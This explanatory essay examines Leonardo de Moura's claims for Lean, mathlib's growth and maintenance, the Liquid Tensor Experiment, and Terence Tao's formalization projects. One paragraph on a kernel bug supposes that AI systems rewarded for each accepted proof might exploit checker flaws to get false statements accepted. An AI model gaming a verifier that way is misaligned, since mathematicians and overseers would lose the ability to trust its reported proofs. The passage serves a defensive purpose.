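# Leonardo de Moura on mathlib and the Lean formalization projects of Kevin Buzzard and Terence Tao

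## What de Moura claims for Lean, and the Liquid Tensor Experiment

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which means that people can write mathematical proofs in it and have a computer check them step by step. Mathematicians call translating ordinary mathematics into such software formalization. A formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Such a proof usually has too many steps for anyone to check by hand.

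The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013 and remains its chief architect. He argues that Lean is changing how mathematicians work, and he regularly cites as evidence mathlib, the library of formalized mathematics that Lean's users build together, and several group projects, including Terence Tao's and Kevin Buzzard's. In his talks he often describes the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team led by Johan Commelin checked a theorem whose author had doubts about the proof. De Moura credits the experiment with getting mathematicians excited about Lean.

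### From Z3 to Lean

De Moura studied in Brazil and learned automated reasoning at SRI International, a research institute in California. He told Gigante in *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning* (2026) that Microsoft hired him in 2006 to build a solver. The solver he built was Z3. A user gives Z3 a list of constraints, and it either finds values that satisfy them or reports that no such values exist. The constraints can describe a Sudoku or the path through a program to a known security hole. In the second case, Z3 either finds an input that an attacker could use or confirms that none exists.

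Z3 lacked a good way for users to help it find a proof. In *Creator of Lean*, an interview on The Peterman Pod, de Moura recalled users who complained that they knew the proof and could not see why Z3 failed to find it. He started Lean so that a person could supply steps of the proof and leave the routine ones to automation. He had software in mind, but the first users were mathematicians.

In April 2023, de Moura announced in *Moving to AWS* (2023) that he was leaving Microsoft for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and would continue to lead Lean. By October 2026 he was a vice president and distinguished scientist there, according to Lorica's introduction in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026). The nonprofit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which he and Sebastian Ullrich launched in August 2023, now develops Lean. De Moura writes in *About Me* that he serves as its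 chief architect in his spare time.

### One small theorem

Lean is easiest to follow on something tiny. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk from April of that year, proved that the square of an odd number is odd. With the names changed, the proof runs:

```
def IsOdd (x : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, x = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square : IsOdd x → IsOdd (x * x) := by
  intro ⟨m, h⟩
  simp [h, IsOdd]
  exists 2 * m * m + 2 * m
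  lia
```

The first line defines x as odd if there is some k with x = 2k + 1. The formal statement comes next: if x is odd, so is x × x. Everything after `by` is the proof, written as commands called tactics. `intro` takes the assumption that x is odd and names what it provides, a number m and the equation x = 2m + 1. `simp` replaces x with 2m + 1 and unfolds the definition, so the goal is now to find a k for which (2m + 1)² = 2k + 1. `exists` supplies 2m² + 2m as k. `lia`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, confirms that the two sides are equal, and no goals remain. A panel beside the code shows the remaining goals as the user works. De Moura likes to compare the process to a game, with the goals as the board and the tactics as moves.

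A bug in a tactic doesn't put the result at risk. The tactics together produce a complete proof in Lean's own language, and a small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks that it proves the statement. (Technically, the statement is a type, the proof is a term, and the kernel checks that the term has that type.) De Moura gives the example of someone trying to show that 3 is odd by offering k = 2. The kernel rejects this because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. A fast kernel is about 5,000 lines of code, he told The Peterman Pod, and several people have written their own.

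The kernel itself can still have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers released a fix for one, discovered by Ramana Kumar, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, even a false one (Lean, 2026). The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that an attacker could have exploited a separate flaw in nanoda at the same time, so a second checker reduces the risk without eliminating it. De Moura told Lorica that two checkers now have proofs of their own correctness. Volunteers formalizing a theorem have little reason to exploit such a bug deliberately, but AI systems that earn a reward for every accepted proof have more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, advises running some tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it.

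A kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. If the definition above had been `x = 2 * k`, Lean would have accepted a proof that squares of even numbers are even, still under the name `odd_square`. Somebody has to read the formal statement, which de Moura calls the "trust anchor", and confirm that it is the theorem they wanted, though this takes only a few seconds for the odd-number example.

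### Dividing a proof

A research proof can need thousands of such statements, and teams divide them up with a blueprint. Someone writes the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, broken into small lemmas, and notes which lemmas each one relies on. Software links each lemma to its Lean counterpart and draws a graph that shows which are finished. A lemma may sit in Lean for months as a statement with a placeholder for its proof, and other people can build on it in the meantime. A contributor picks a lemma and proves it from the lemmas it relies on. If the kernel accepts the proof, it fits with the rest of the project, because everyone is working from the same formal statements. Commelin wrote in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* (2022) that contributors "don't need to understand the big picture".

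### What de Moura claims

The simplest of de Moura's three claims is that Lean can handle research mathematics. De Moura (2025) listed ten formalizations under the heading "Only the Beginning" in his May talk, *Verified Collaboration*. They included the independence of the continuum hypothesis and Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem, which was unfinished at the time.

He also claims that checked proofs let people collaborate without trusting one another. "You don't need to trust me to use my proofs," he said in the same talk. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, he said he thought that what mathematicians love most about Lean is being able to work with people they have never met. He described this as "almost like the mathematician is a program manager who sets the architecture", while others around the world "fill the holes".

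His boldest claim is that formal proofs help people to grasp and revise mathematics too large for anyone to hold in mind. In May 2025 he spoke of navigating "thick jungles" that are "beyond our cognitive abilities". In a talk in April 2026 he put the point more sharply: "The real bottleneck in mathematics is not proof. It is comprehension." He also called formal mathematics "maintainable", meaning that someone can change a theorem and let Lean find which parts of the proof no longer work.

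When asked to compare Lean with its rivals on The Peterman Pod, de Moura said he was "completely biased". Lean was a research project for its first ten years, and for most of them it depended on the goodwill of managers at Microsoft. In *The Making of Lean* (2025), de Moura recalled telling the community at Lean Together 2021, a meeting of Lean users, that "we need success stories to keep the project alive". The Lean FRO must support itself by August 2028. Its largest donations so far have come from AWS, de Moura's employer, and it also receives funding from the Simons Foundation, which published the remark about program managers. This doesn't make him wrong, but he chooses which cases to cite and has good reason to choose the ones that went well.

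### Scholze's challenge

The success he needed had already begun when he made that plea in 2021. On 5 December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist at Bonn, published a challenge on Buzzard's blog, *Liquid tensor experiment*, asking for a computer check of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. (De Moura dates the challenge to November in his talks.) Commelin had wanted a public statement of this kind before he started. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he feared spending two years on the work, announcing that the proof was fine, and hearing that everyone already knew this because Scholze had proved it.

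The theorem belongs to a plan to rebuild part of the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians describe closeness and continuity with topological spaces, and addition with groups, but the two do not combine well. For example, the real line can be given its usual notion of closeness, or it can be treated as a set of numbers all isolated from one another. The map from the isolated version to the usual one that sends each number to itself is continuous, respects addition and matches the numbers one to one. Yet the two versions are different objects, and the two usual algebraic tools for measuring the difference both give zero.

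Clausen and Scholze replace topological spaces with condensed sets, which describe a space by the maps into it from profinite sets. Profinite sets are limits of finite sets, and Scholze calls some of them "clouds of dust". For example, the infinite strings of decimal digits form a profinite set, and gluing together pairs such as 0.0999… and 0.1000… turns it into the interval from 0 to 1. With condensed sets, the difference between the two real lines is itself an object, and algebra works again.

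The method worked beautifully for the p-adic numbers, the number systems Scholze usually works in, but for the real numbers the first version collapsed to nothing. The repair was a class of "liquid" vector spaces, and it depends on this theorem. Let 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, let S be a profinite set, let M be the space of p′-measures on S, and let V be a p-Banach space, a complete space in which multiplying a vector by a multiplies its size by |a|ᵖ instead of |a|. Then

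Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

The group Ext¹ describes the ways to build a larger object from V and M other than setting them side by side, and the higher groups describe more elaborate versions of these constructions. The theorem rules all of them out. If it were false, the ordinary rules of algebra would not hold for liquid spaces.

Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof, "almost getting crazy over it", and wrote that "nobody else has dared to look at the details". Study groups around the world had stopped before reaching the proof. He expected other mathematicians to use the theorem as a black box, so a mistake might never be found, and he admitted that he had once persuaded top mathematicians of a proof that turned out to have a fatal error. The argument was also worrying because it moves from the real numbers to a ring of power series with integer coefficients, and then needs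 a hierarchy of constants, each chosen in the right order. He called its central step perhaps "the most logically involved statement I have ever proved".

### What the team did

Scholze told Commelin that he was unsure of one lemma, Theorem 9.4 in his lecture notes, and Commelin made it the first target. Just stating it formally took Commelin a month, as he recounted in *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023). The formal statement, which appears in the Lean community's project update, also titled *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, requires that for every m there be constants that work for all finite sets S and all suitable spaces V at once. So if an estimate in the middle of the proof had needed a much larger constant than Scholze had allowed, the rest could have failed.

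About fifteen people contributed, and they finished the lemma in May 2021. They worked without AI, in Lean 3. Volunteers were maintaining Lean 3 while de Moura, by his own account still bitter with the community, concentrated on Lean 4. The proof held, and the slips the team found needed only small corrections. One of them, a subtlety about norms, had Scholze "sweating a little bit" for a day. Deriving the main theorem from the lemma took another year. Commelin dated its completion to the afternoon of 14 July 2022 in *blogpost* (2022), his draft of the announcement.

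That strongly supports the claim that Lean can handle research mathematics, because the theorem was new, its author was unsure of it, and checking it in Lean removed his doubt.

### Did they simplify a proof they did not understand?

De Moura's favourite claim about the project is that the team simplified Scholze's proof "without fully understanding the entire proof". He told The Peterman Pod that this was "mind boggling", and compared the team to a programmer who improves code on a gut feeling. Accounts from the people involved support about half of this claim.

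The team did simplify Scholze's proof. It relied on Breen–Deligne resolutions, which replace an abelian group with a chain of more manageable ones, and the team found an easier substitute. Commelin also did begin without understanding the proof. His attempts to follow it on paper "all failed dramatically", he said in 2022. A contributor with one lemma to prove did not need to follow the rest.

But Commelin's understanding grew gradually and was, he says, "strongly aided by Lean." In a second post, written after the lemma was done and a year before the project ended, Scholze asked himself who, apart from the authors, now understood the proof. He answered, "I guess the computer does, as does Johan Commelin." The simplification also seems to have come from more than a gut feeling. The team had written down the properties they needed from a Breen–Deligne resolution, and then discovered an easier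 object that behaved similarly. Knowing which properties a proof uses means understanding that part of it rather well. De Moura's wording may still be literally true, since someone can understand much of a proof without "fully" understanding the "entire" proof. But it is more accurate, and arguably more to Lean's credit, to say that Commelin came to understand by formalizing a proof that he had failed to understand by reading.

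Scholze also learned why his own argument worked, which he had not known when he issued the challenge. The formalization required a good deal of convex geometry for a well-known result called Gordan's lemma, and seeing this made him realize that the proof turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex one over the integers. A patient person might have found this with pencil and paper, but nobody had. Scholze said that he had been unable to keep all the objects in his "RAM" while he was looking for the proof. De Moura took the phrase "thick jungle" from Scholze, who praised Lean as an assistant in finding a way through one.

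### Trust, and strangers

The experiment fits the claim about trust less neatly. The final formal statement depends on more than 1,000 definitions, and Commelin concedes that checking them all by hand "is not realistic". The team instead wrote five short files of examples, each showing that one of the main objects behaves as a mathematician would expect. Commelin calls this abductive reasoning, which infers the most likely explanation. If the objects behave as expected, their definitions are probably correct. This evidence is sensible but less rigorous than a kernel check, and a reader who relies on it is still trusting somebody's judgement.

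Scholze's confidence also came from more than the kernel. After the project was complete, he wrote that watching the team follow his manuscript line by line and catch small slips had changed his mind. He found the second half of the work impressive, but it had "not added anything to my confidence", which he joked was already at 100%. He thought that checking the definitions was unfeasible, and that a human could more easily become convinced that the formal proof contained enough of the right ideas. The July 2022 result, which de Moura presents as "Achieving the Unthinkable", therefore mattered less to Scholze, who had asked for the check, than the previous year's lemma.

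As for strangers filling holes, the blueprint did let people work on separate pieces, and the pieces fitted together. But Commelin himself compared his fifteen or so contributors with about fifteen for the Feit–Thompson theorem, formalized in the proof assistant Coq, and about twenty for the Kepler conjecture, formalized in the HOL family of systems. Teams of this size could already divide up a formal proof without Lean. Not all of Commelin's contributors were strangers, either. He, Buzzard and Patrick Massot had earlier worked together on a formal definition of Scholze's perfectoid spaces. Scholze also answered questions online throughout the project.

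## Mathlib: how a volunteer library grew to two million lines

Commelin's team built the Liquid Tensor Experiment on top of mathlib. The library was part of the Lean code base until 2017, when de Moura and his colleagues decided at the end of the Big Proof meeting to move it into its own repository. In *The Making of Lean*, de Moura describes Lean's development model as a cathedral and mathlib's as a bazaar. The terms come from Eric Raymond's essay on open-source software and distinguish design by a small, closed group from development open to anyone. De Moura decided what went into Lean, while mathlib accepted work from anyone who could get it through review.

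Years of quarrels followed. De Moura was the only person working full-time on Lean, and mathlib's contributors wanted more from it than he could deliver. He recalls "heated exchanges" with Mario Carneiro, a contributor, and many threats to fork Lean, or copy its code and develop the copy separately. He told Jeremy Avigad, Lean's first user, that he was ignoring Kim Morrison because he had found no other way to recover his sanity. "From my point of view, they are a bunch of entitled brats," he said of the community. When he started planning Lean 4 in 2018, he kept the code private.

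Mathlib still grew. The counts below come from de Moura's May 2026 talk, his interview with Gigante, the Lean community's *2021 the bottom line*, Brasca's talk *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022), van Doorn's announcement *2 million* (2025), and Asher's essay *Formalize everything, now!* (2026).

| Date | Lines | Theorems | Contributors to date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
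| 2018 | about 40,000 | | | Gigante |
| End of 2020 | 455,152 | 44,038 | 132 | Lean community |
| End of 2021 | 745,259 | 72,847 | 209 | Lean community |
| September 2022 | | 99,058 | 275 | Brasca |
| October 2025 | 2 million | | | van Doorn |
| May 2026 | over 2.2 million | over 270,000 | over 750 | de Moura |
| September 2026 | about 2.5 million | | | Asher |

These totals include comments and blank lines. When van Doorn announced the two-millionth line, another user counted about 1.25 million lines of actual code.

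Mathlib also grew more steadily than de Moura's word "viral" suggests. It gained about 290,000 lines in 2021 and then averaged about 330,000 a year until October 2025, even though the number of people who had ever contributed roughly tripled. In *mathlib growth*, Commelin (2021) had already noticed this pattern and offered one explanation, that an old contributor stops for every new one who joins. Growth has been faster since October 2025, with about half a million lines added in the eleven months to September 2026.

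### Moving a million lines to Lean 4

Lean 4 could not run code written for Lean 3. In 2018 this didn't worry de Moura much because, as he told Gigante, people could have rewritten 40,000 lines from scratch if they had to. But Lean 4 took three years, and by then mathlib had passed a million lines. Sceptics expected a repeat of Python 3, whose incompatibility with Python 2 had divided programmers for years.

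De Moura made peace with the community in 2022 and hired Carneiro and Morrison, with whom he had clashed, to rewrite mathlib's tactics for Lean 4. Carneiro had also worked on mathport, a program that roughly translated Lean 3 files into Lean 4. Volunteers then corrected its output file by file. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) puts the pace at roughly a dozen files a day for ten months. Where a faithful translation failed, the volunteers left a note describing the workaround. When they finished in the summer of 2023, there were well over 5,000 notes, of which about 1,500 remained two years later.

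This is good evidence for de Moura's claim that formal mathematics is maintainable. Nobody had to reread a million lines to find out whether the proofs had survived, because Lean 4 checked them all again. (It could not check that every definition still meant the same thing.)

### How a contribution gets in

Someone who has proved a lemma that mathlib lacks can submit it on the website GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change that other people can inspect and discuss. Automatic checks compile the library with the change and confirm that it adds no extra axioms and contains no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

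Mathlib also uses linters, programs that enforce conventions, and had more than fifty in 2025. Some only check formatting, but others catch mathematical slips. One warns when a proof never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, which can mean that the theorem holds more generally than its author realized. Another, still a prototype, flags risky subtraction of natural numbers. These can't be negative, so Lean makes 2 − 3 equal to 0.

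Anyone may then comment on the code, and a group of experienced reviewers can recommend a pull request to the maintainers, who have the final say. There were about 30 maintainers in 2025. Baanen and colleagues compare the reviewers to journal referees and the maintainers to editors. Once a maintainer approves a change, a program called bors merges it if the library still passes every test.

Since Lean has already checked the proof, reviewers look at whether the lemma is in the right place, general enough and convenient for others to use. This qualifies de Moura's claim that people can collaborate without trusting one another. Nobody has to worry that a newcomer's proof contains a mistake, but getting it into mathlib still depends on the judgement of a few dozen people, most of whom also have teaching or administrative jobs.

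Reviewers care about design because everything in mathlib has to fit together. One person might define the odd numbers in de Moura's small example as numbers of the form 2k + 1, and another as numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 2. Nobody can apply a theorem that uses the first definition to numbers defined the second way until someone proves that the two definitions agree. That proof is quick for odd numbers, but could be a project in itself for the objects of modern geometry.

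SampCert, a library of verified privacy software from AWS, benefited from mathlib's shared definitions. Its proofs use Fourier analysis, number theory and topology, and mathlib supplied all three. Jean-Baptiste Tristan, who led the project, said it "would not exist without Mathlib".

Asher illustrates how much work a gap in the library can add. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The disproof is short but depends on class field theory, a part of number theory then missing from mathlib. One formalization assumed two results from that theory and ran to about 33,000 lines, while the version that proved everything needed 1.2 million.

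### Why it grew, and whether anything rivals it

De Moura gave Gigante three reasons for Lean's success: he listened to users, he made sure Lean could handle large developments, and he made it extensible. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the period from 2018 until the start of 2021, when he developed Lean 4 in private and stayed away from the community's first two Lean Together meetings. Mathlib grew more than tenfold in those years.

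Lean's extensibility explains that period better. De Moura had no staff, so he let users change Lean, and they wrote tactics and linters without waiting for him. He counts about 50,000 lines of such extensions in mathlib, or one line in forty.

Users also helped mathlib scale. The library once had a separate definition for each combination of an algebraic structure with an ordering, such as ordered monoids, ordered groups and linearly ordered groups. When Lean checked whether something was a monoid, it searched through these as well. Yuyang Zhao split the combinations into the algebra, the ordering and a condition that the two are compatible, and the whole library compiled 6% faster. A similar change by Anne Baanen cut the number of computer instructions needed to build mathlib by 19%.

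Mathlib is smaller than at least two other libraries of formal proofs. Baanen and colleagues put mathlib at 1.9 million lines in 2025, against 3.7 million for the library of Mizar, a much older system, and 4.8 million for the Archive of Formal Proofs, the library for the proof assistant Isabelle. About half of the archive's articles concern algorithms, so Mizar's may be the larger mathematical library. In his May 2026 talk, de Moura listed mathlib's size and concluded, "No competing proof assistant has this engagement," which would be wrong if he meant size. Lean's own website more cautiously calls mathlib "one of the most extensive" libraries. Size is also an imperfect guide to what mathematicians can formalize with a proof assistant. The main mathematical library for Rocq (formerly Coq) has only about 150,000 lines, yet mathematicians used Rocq to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem.

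De Moura is probably right about engagement. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Statistics* listed 430 authors when the archive had about 3.7 million lines, compared with 750 or more for mathlib. That count is older than de Moura's, so the gap may be smaller. But mathlib's contributors have to do more, because they all work on one connected library rather than on separate entries as in the archive.

### Keeping it going

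In 2023 the Lean FRO opened a talk with a question from Joseph Myers, a Lean user, about whether mathlib could grow to a hundred times its size, with changes arriving a hundred times as fast, and whether anyone would maintain the proofs afterwards. Two years later mathlib had roughly doubled in size, and reviewing changes was already a strain. Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 open pull requests, or 50 for each maintainer, although some were waiting for the people who submitted them.

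Some of their remedies save the maintainers' time. Michael Rothgang and others built a dashboard that sorts pull requests by what is holding them up and shows the total time each has waited for review, which GitHub does not show. An experimental program suggests reviewers based on their expertise and how much work they can take on.

When somebody renames a theorem, mathlib keeps the old name working for several months and shows users a warning with the replacement. A weekly report counts known shortcuts in the code that will eventually need fixing. Baanen and colleagues worry that this report encourages people to fix the shortcuts it counts and neglect others, so they also keep a list of problems that are harder to measure.

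### The flywheel

In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, de Moura argues that AI makes a good library more valuable. He describes a "flywheel" in which AI systems trained on compact, well-organized formal proofs learn to write better proofs, which make the library more useful and attract more contributors. Strong tactics help by shortening proofs. De Moura gives the example of `grind`, which he developed with Morrison. In one case it replaced forty lines with a single command. An AI system that can use `grind` has far fewer steps to search through.

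His main evidence is how AI systems performed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and in 2025 Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold and ByteDance's SEED Prover reached silver. All three used Lean. This shows that leading AI developers chose Lean, but not that compact proofs made their systems better. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, whom de Moura quotes in support, credited Lean's "extensibility and verification capabilities" rather than compact proofs.

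*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) is a better test of whether the library helps AI. It has 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources. AI systems must translate a proof from ordinary language into Lean, along with any definitions and lemmas that mathlib lacks. Their success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether they could build the missing pieces. A larger library should therefore make AI more capable, whatever the style of its proofs.

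The claim that better AI in turn enlarges mathlib has the weakest support. Asher notes that most of the background mathematics in recent AI formalizations never reaches mathlib. For example, Anthropic says that its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is not in a form suitable for mathlib.

For now, AI may be more useful to mathlib for maintenance. In his May 2026 talk, de Moura said that Morrison had shown him a revision in which AI changed more than 10,000 lines across the library. He said he had thought of his tolerance for painful work as his "superpower", and that it was "no longer relevant". If AI can do this routinely, it would relieve mathlib's volunteers of one of their heaviest burdens, though people would still have to judge whether a revision was a good idea.

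### Should AI formalize everything?

By autumn 2026, AI could write formal mathematics far faster than mathlib's reviewers could read it. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, described three formalizations that he and collaborators had produced within two or three weeks. Together they totalled almost 900,000 lines, more than mathlib had added in the previous eleven months.

Asher wants to use this capacity to formalize all known mathematics. He backs a proposal by Jared Duker Lichtman, who estimates that the work would take about 10 billion lines and compares it to the Human Genome Project. Asher argues that machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that they can build only on what somebody has already formalized. At present every project has to formalize its own foundations, and he would rather have that work done once.

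In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues, including Commelin and Morrison, share the goal but object to rushing it. They argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize sphere-packing results that another team was already working on. That other team found the code more trouble to clean up than to replace, so they discarded it and started again, still with plenty of help from AI.

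They also fear lasting harm, writing that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." A huge library that nobody uses would waste millions of dollars, and it could discourage people from doing the work properly and disrupt the habits on which research depends.

Their examples are better evidence of waste than of lasting harm. The sphere-packing team discarded the bad code and carried on, and Buzzard is continuing his Fermat project despite Anthropic's proof. But a loss of incentive would take longer to appear, and it might keep younger mathematicians from ever starting such a project. The signatories also acknowledge one case where checking was valuable in itself. OpenAI's written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that it was correct.

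Asher had already conceded part of their case by writing that Anthropic's code would be difficult to build on, and he wants a public library that defines each concept once. The disagreement is largely over speed and who decides what is good enough. According to Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Avigad and colleagues think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years. They want people to manage the libraries, with public review and high standards from the start, because they consider it counterproductive to accept bad code and fix it later.

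One way to protect mathlib's reviewers is to send AI-written mathematics elsewhere. Morrison and Commelin have proposed a library called merely-true. According to thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, it would require only that its theorems have proofs, however repetitive or badly documented. The proposal seems inconsistent with the warning Morrison and Commelin both signed, unless keeping the library separate contains the harm. Lean Pool, a collection of 129 projects and about 900,000 lines, has an intermediate standard, using linters and AI judgement in place of human review. Avigad and colleagues also support Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and other AI systems review.

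The company Axiom has since tried to show that AI can produce a reusable library quickly. On 4 November 2026 it released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, an AI-written version of a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry. At 16 million lines, it is more than six times the size of mathlib, and each Lean declaration links to the passage it formalizes. Axiom says it could not have done this without the years the Lean and mathlib communities had spent building a library and the abstractions to organize it. That supports de Moura's view of mathlib as a foundation for AI, although the new library is separate from mathlib.

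## Terence Tao's two projects: a new theorem and 22 million small questions

In November 2014, on a panel with four other prizewinners, the Fields medalist Terence Tao predicted that mathematicians might one day work on projects with hundreds of other people, and that computers might check the results instead of referees. His predictions met with more disbelief than anything the other panelists said, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026).

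Tao first used Lean in 2023, to formalize a paper of his own. At one step `linarith`, a tactic that derives inequalities from other inequalities, kept failing. The step needed n − 3 to be greater than 0, but Tao had assumed only that n was greater than 2, which allows n to be 3. De Moura used the story in his April 2026 talk to argue that "even the best mathematicians benefit from machine checking." That is fair, though the slip was small, since it affected only one value of n and Tao dealt with it in a footnote to the published paper.

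De Moura told The Peterman Pod that Tao didn't expect to repeat the experience, but had another Lean project a week later.

### A new theorem

The new project was to formalize a theorem that Tao had just proved with Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners in *On a conjecture of Marton* (2023). Katalin Marton's conjecture, better known as the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR), is about sets that grow only a little when you add their members together.

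Take all strings of n bits, and add them position by position with 1 + 1 = 0. These strings form a vector space over the field with two elements, written F₂ⁿ. For a set A of strings, the sumset A + A contains every sum of two members of A. If A is a subspace, such as all the strings that end in 0, the sum of two members is always another member, so A + A is no larger than A. Most sets grow much more. PFR concerns those that grow by at most a factor K:

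If |A + A| ≤ K|A|, then A can be covered by at most a constant times Kᶜ cosets of some subspace H no larger than A.

A coset is a copy of H shifted by a fixed string. The exponent c is the same for every set. For example, suppose A contains 000, 100, 010 and 001. Its sumset has seven members, every three-bit string except 111, so K is 7/4. The four strings that end in 0 form a subspace H that contains three members of A, and the coset of strings that end in 1 contains the fourth, so two cosets cover A.

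Mathematicians already had a weaker result. The list *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gave a bound of 2 to the power of a constant times (log K)⁴, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of K. The new proof gave a fixed power of K, with c = 12.

Tao and a group of volunteers formalized it in roughly three weeks in late 2023, working from a blueprint. He posted lists of unfinished tasks on the Lean community's chat forum, and volunteers claimed them first-come, first-served. Tao recorded who had taken what, and anyone who got stuck could hand a task back. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) describe this system in *The Equational Theories Project* and note that it took up a lot of the organisers' time. The proof uses Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the group spent much of the first few days deciding how to express it in Lean.

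On 19 November, during the project, Tao (2023) wrote on Mastodon that Lean and the blueprint had achieved a "decoupling". As Commelin had found, contributors did not need to understand the whole proof. Mathematicians who did could work on the blueprint without knowing Lean, and Lean experts could improve the definitions without knowing the field. This closely fits de Moura's picture of the mathematician as a program manager. But Tao, the manager here, was also one of the four people who had found the proof, so the volunteers were working for someone who already understood it.

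The hard parts of the mathematics were not always the hard parts to formalize. In slides for a September 2025 talk, also titled *The Equational Theories Project*, Tao recalled that the last result the team needed was that the sets {1}, {2} and {3, 4} have no members in common.

AI played a small part. Tao used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. After writing one line of Lean, he would describe a similar line in English, and Copilot would often produce it correctly. For example, once he had defined a quantity I₁, Copilot could write the definition of I₂.

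### Changing 12 to 11

In April 2024, *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in F₂ⁿ* (Liao, 2024) reduced the exponent with what Liao calls "a few simple refinements" to the proof. The proof uses a version of PFR about random variables, which has its own constant, and the exponent in PFR is at most one more than that constant. Liao lowered the constant to 10, which makes the exponent 11, and then used a further argument to reach 9.

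De Moura quotes Tao telling the podcaster Lex Fridman how the team updated the Lean proof. They changed the 12 in the main theorem to 11 and ran the compiler. There were thousands of lines of code, and "90% of them still work," Tao said. The compiler's errors showed which lines needed new mathematics.

This is a better example of maintainable mathematics than mathlib's move to Lean 4, because here the theorem itself changed. The detail Lean requires helped. Tao notes in his slides that formal proofs of this kind are easier to write with explicit constants, whereas mathematicians writing for people often use notation that hides them.

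It was also a favourable case, because Liao had kept the structure of the original argument. A completely different proof of PFR would have reused far less of the code. Tao gave the 90% figure in conversation.

### 22 million questions

Both PFR and the Liquid Tensor Experiment started from a written proof. Tao wanted to know whether a large group could use Lean to discover new mathematics.

In July 2023 someone asked on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, how two algebraic laws were related. Tao helped answer a follow-up question and then suggested on social media that somebody map the relations among many more laws. People found the idea interesting, but nobody volunteered, so in September 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project himself.

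The project is about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that takes any two members and gives a member of the set. The operation doesn't have to obey any laws, but it may obey some, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, or the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. There are 4,694 laws that use ◇ at most four times. For each ordered pair of these laws, the project asked whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

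Some of the answers take one line. If x = x ◇ y for every x and y, then x = x ◇ (y ◇ x) as well, because y ◇ x is one of the values that y can take. When the answer is no, a single counterexample is enough. Here is one that shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law:

| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

This is NAND, an operation used in computer circuits, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. NAND is commutative because the table is symmetric. It is not associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1. Lean can check all of this by working through the cases. The same table also answers many other questions, because a law that holds for NAND cannot imply a law that fails for it.

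### What settled them

About 63% of the implications are false. Contributors searched all of the roughly 4.3 billion tables with two, three or four elements and found that 524 of them were enough to refute 96% of the false implications. The search took 165 hours of processor time.

For larger magmas, they often defined the operation with a formula. For example, on the numbers from 0 to 10, x ◇ y can be the remainder when x + 7y is divided by 11. This operation satisfies x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y) but not x = x ◇ x, so the first law does not imply the second.

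Some false implications have no finite counterexample. For example, the law x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z) does not imply the law x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x, but every finite magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The first law means that, for any fixed y, the products y ◇ w include every element. In a finite magma this is possible only if different values of w give different products, and the second law then follows. For an infinite counterexample, take the integers and let x ◇ y be 2x minus half of y, rounding the half down. For a fixed y the products still include every integer, but w = 0 and w = 1 give the same one. The first law holds, but the second fails at x = 1, where its right-hand side is 0.

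About two dozen of the false implications needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest task was to show that x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). This took several months. Several contributors wrote the Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

The true implications were much easier. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. The project used this rule, along with a symmetry that reverses the order of every product, to reduce more than eight million true implications to 10,657 that needed their own proofs. The project had formally proved all of them after nine days.

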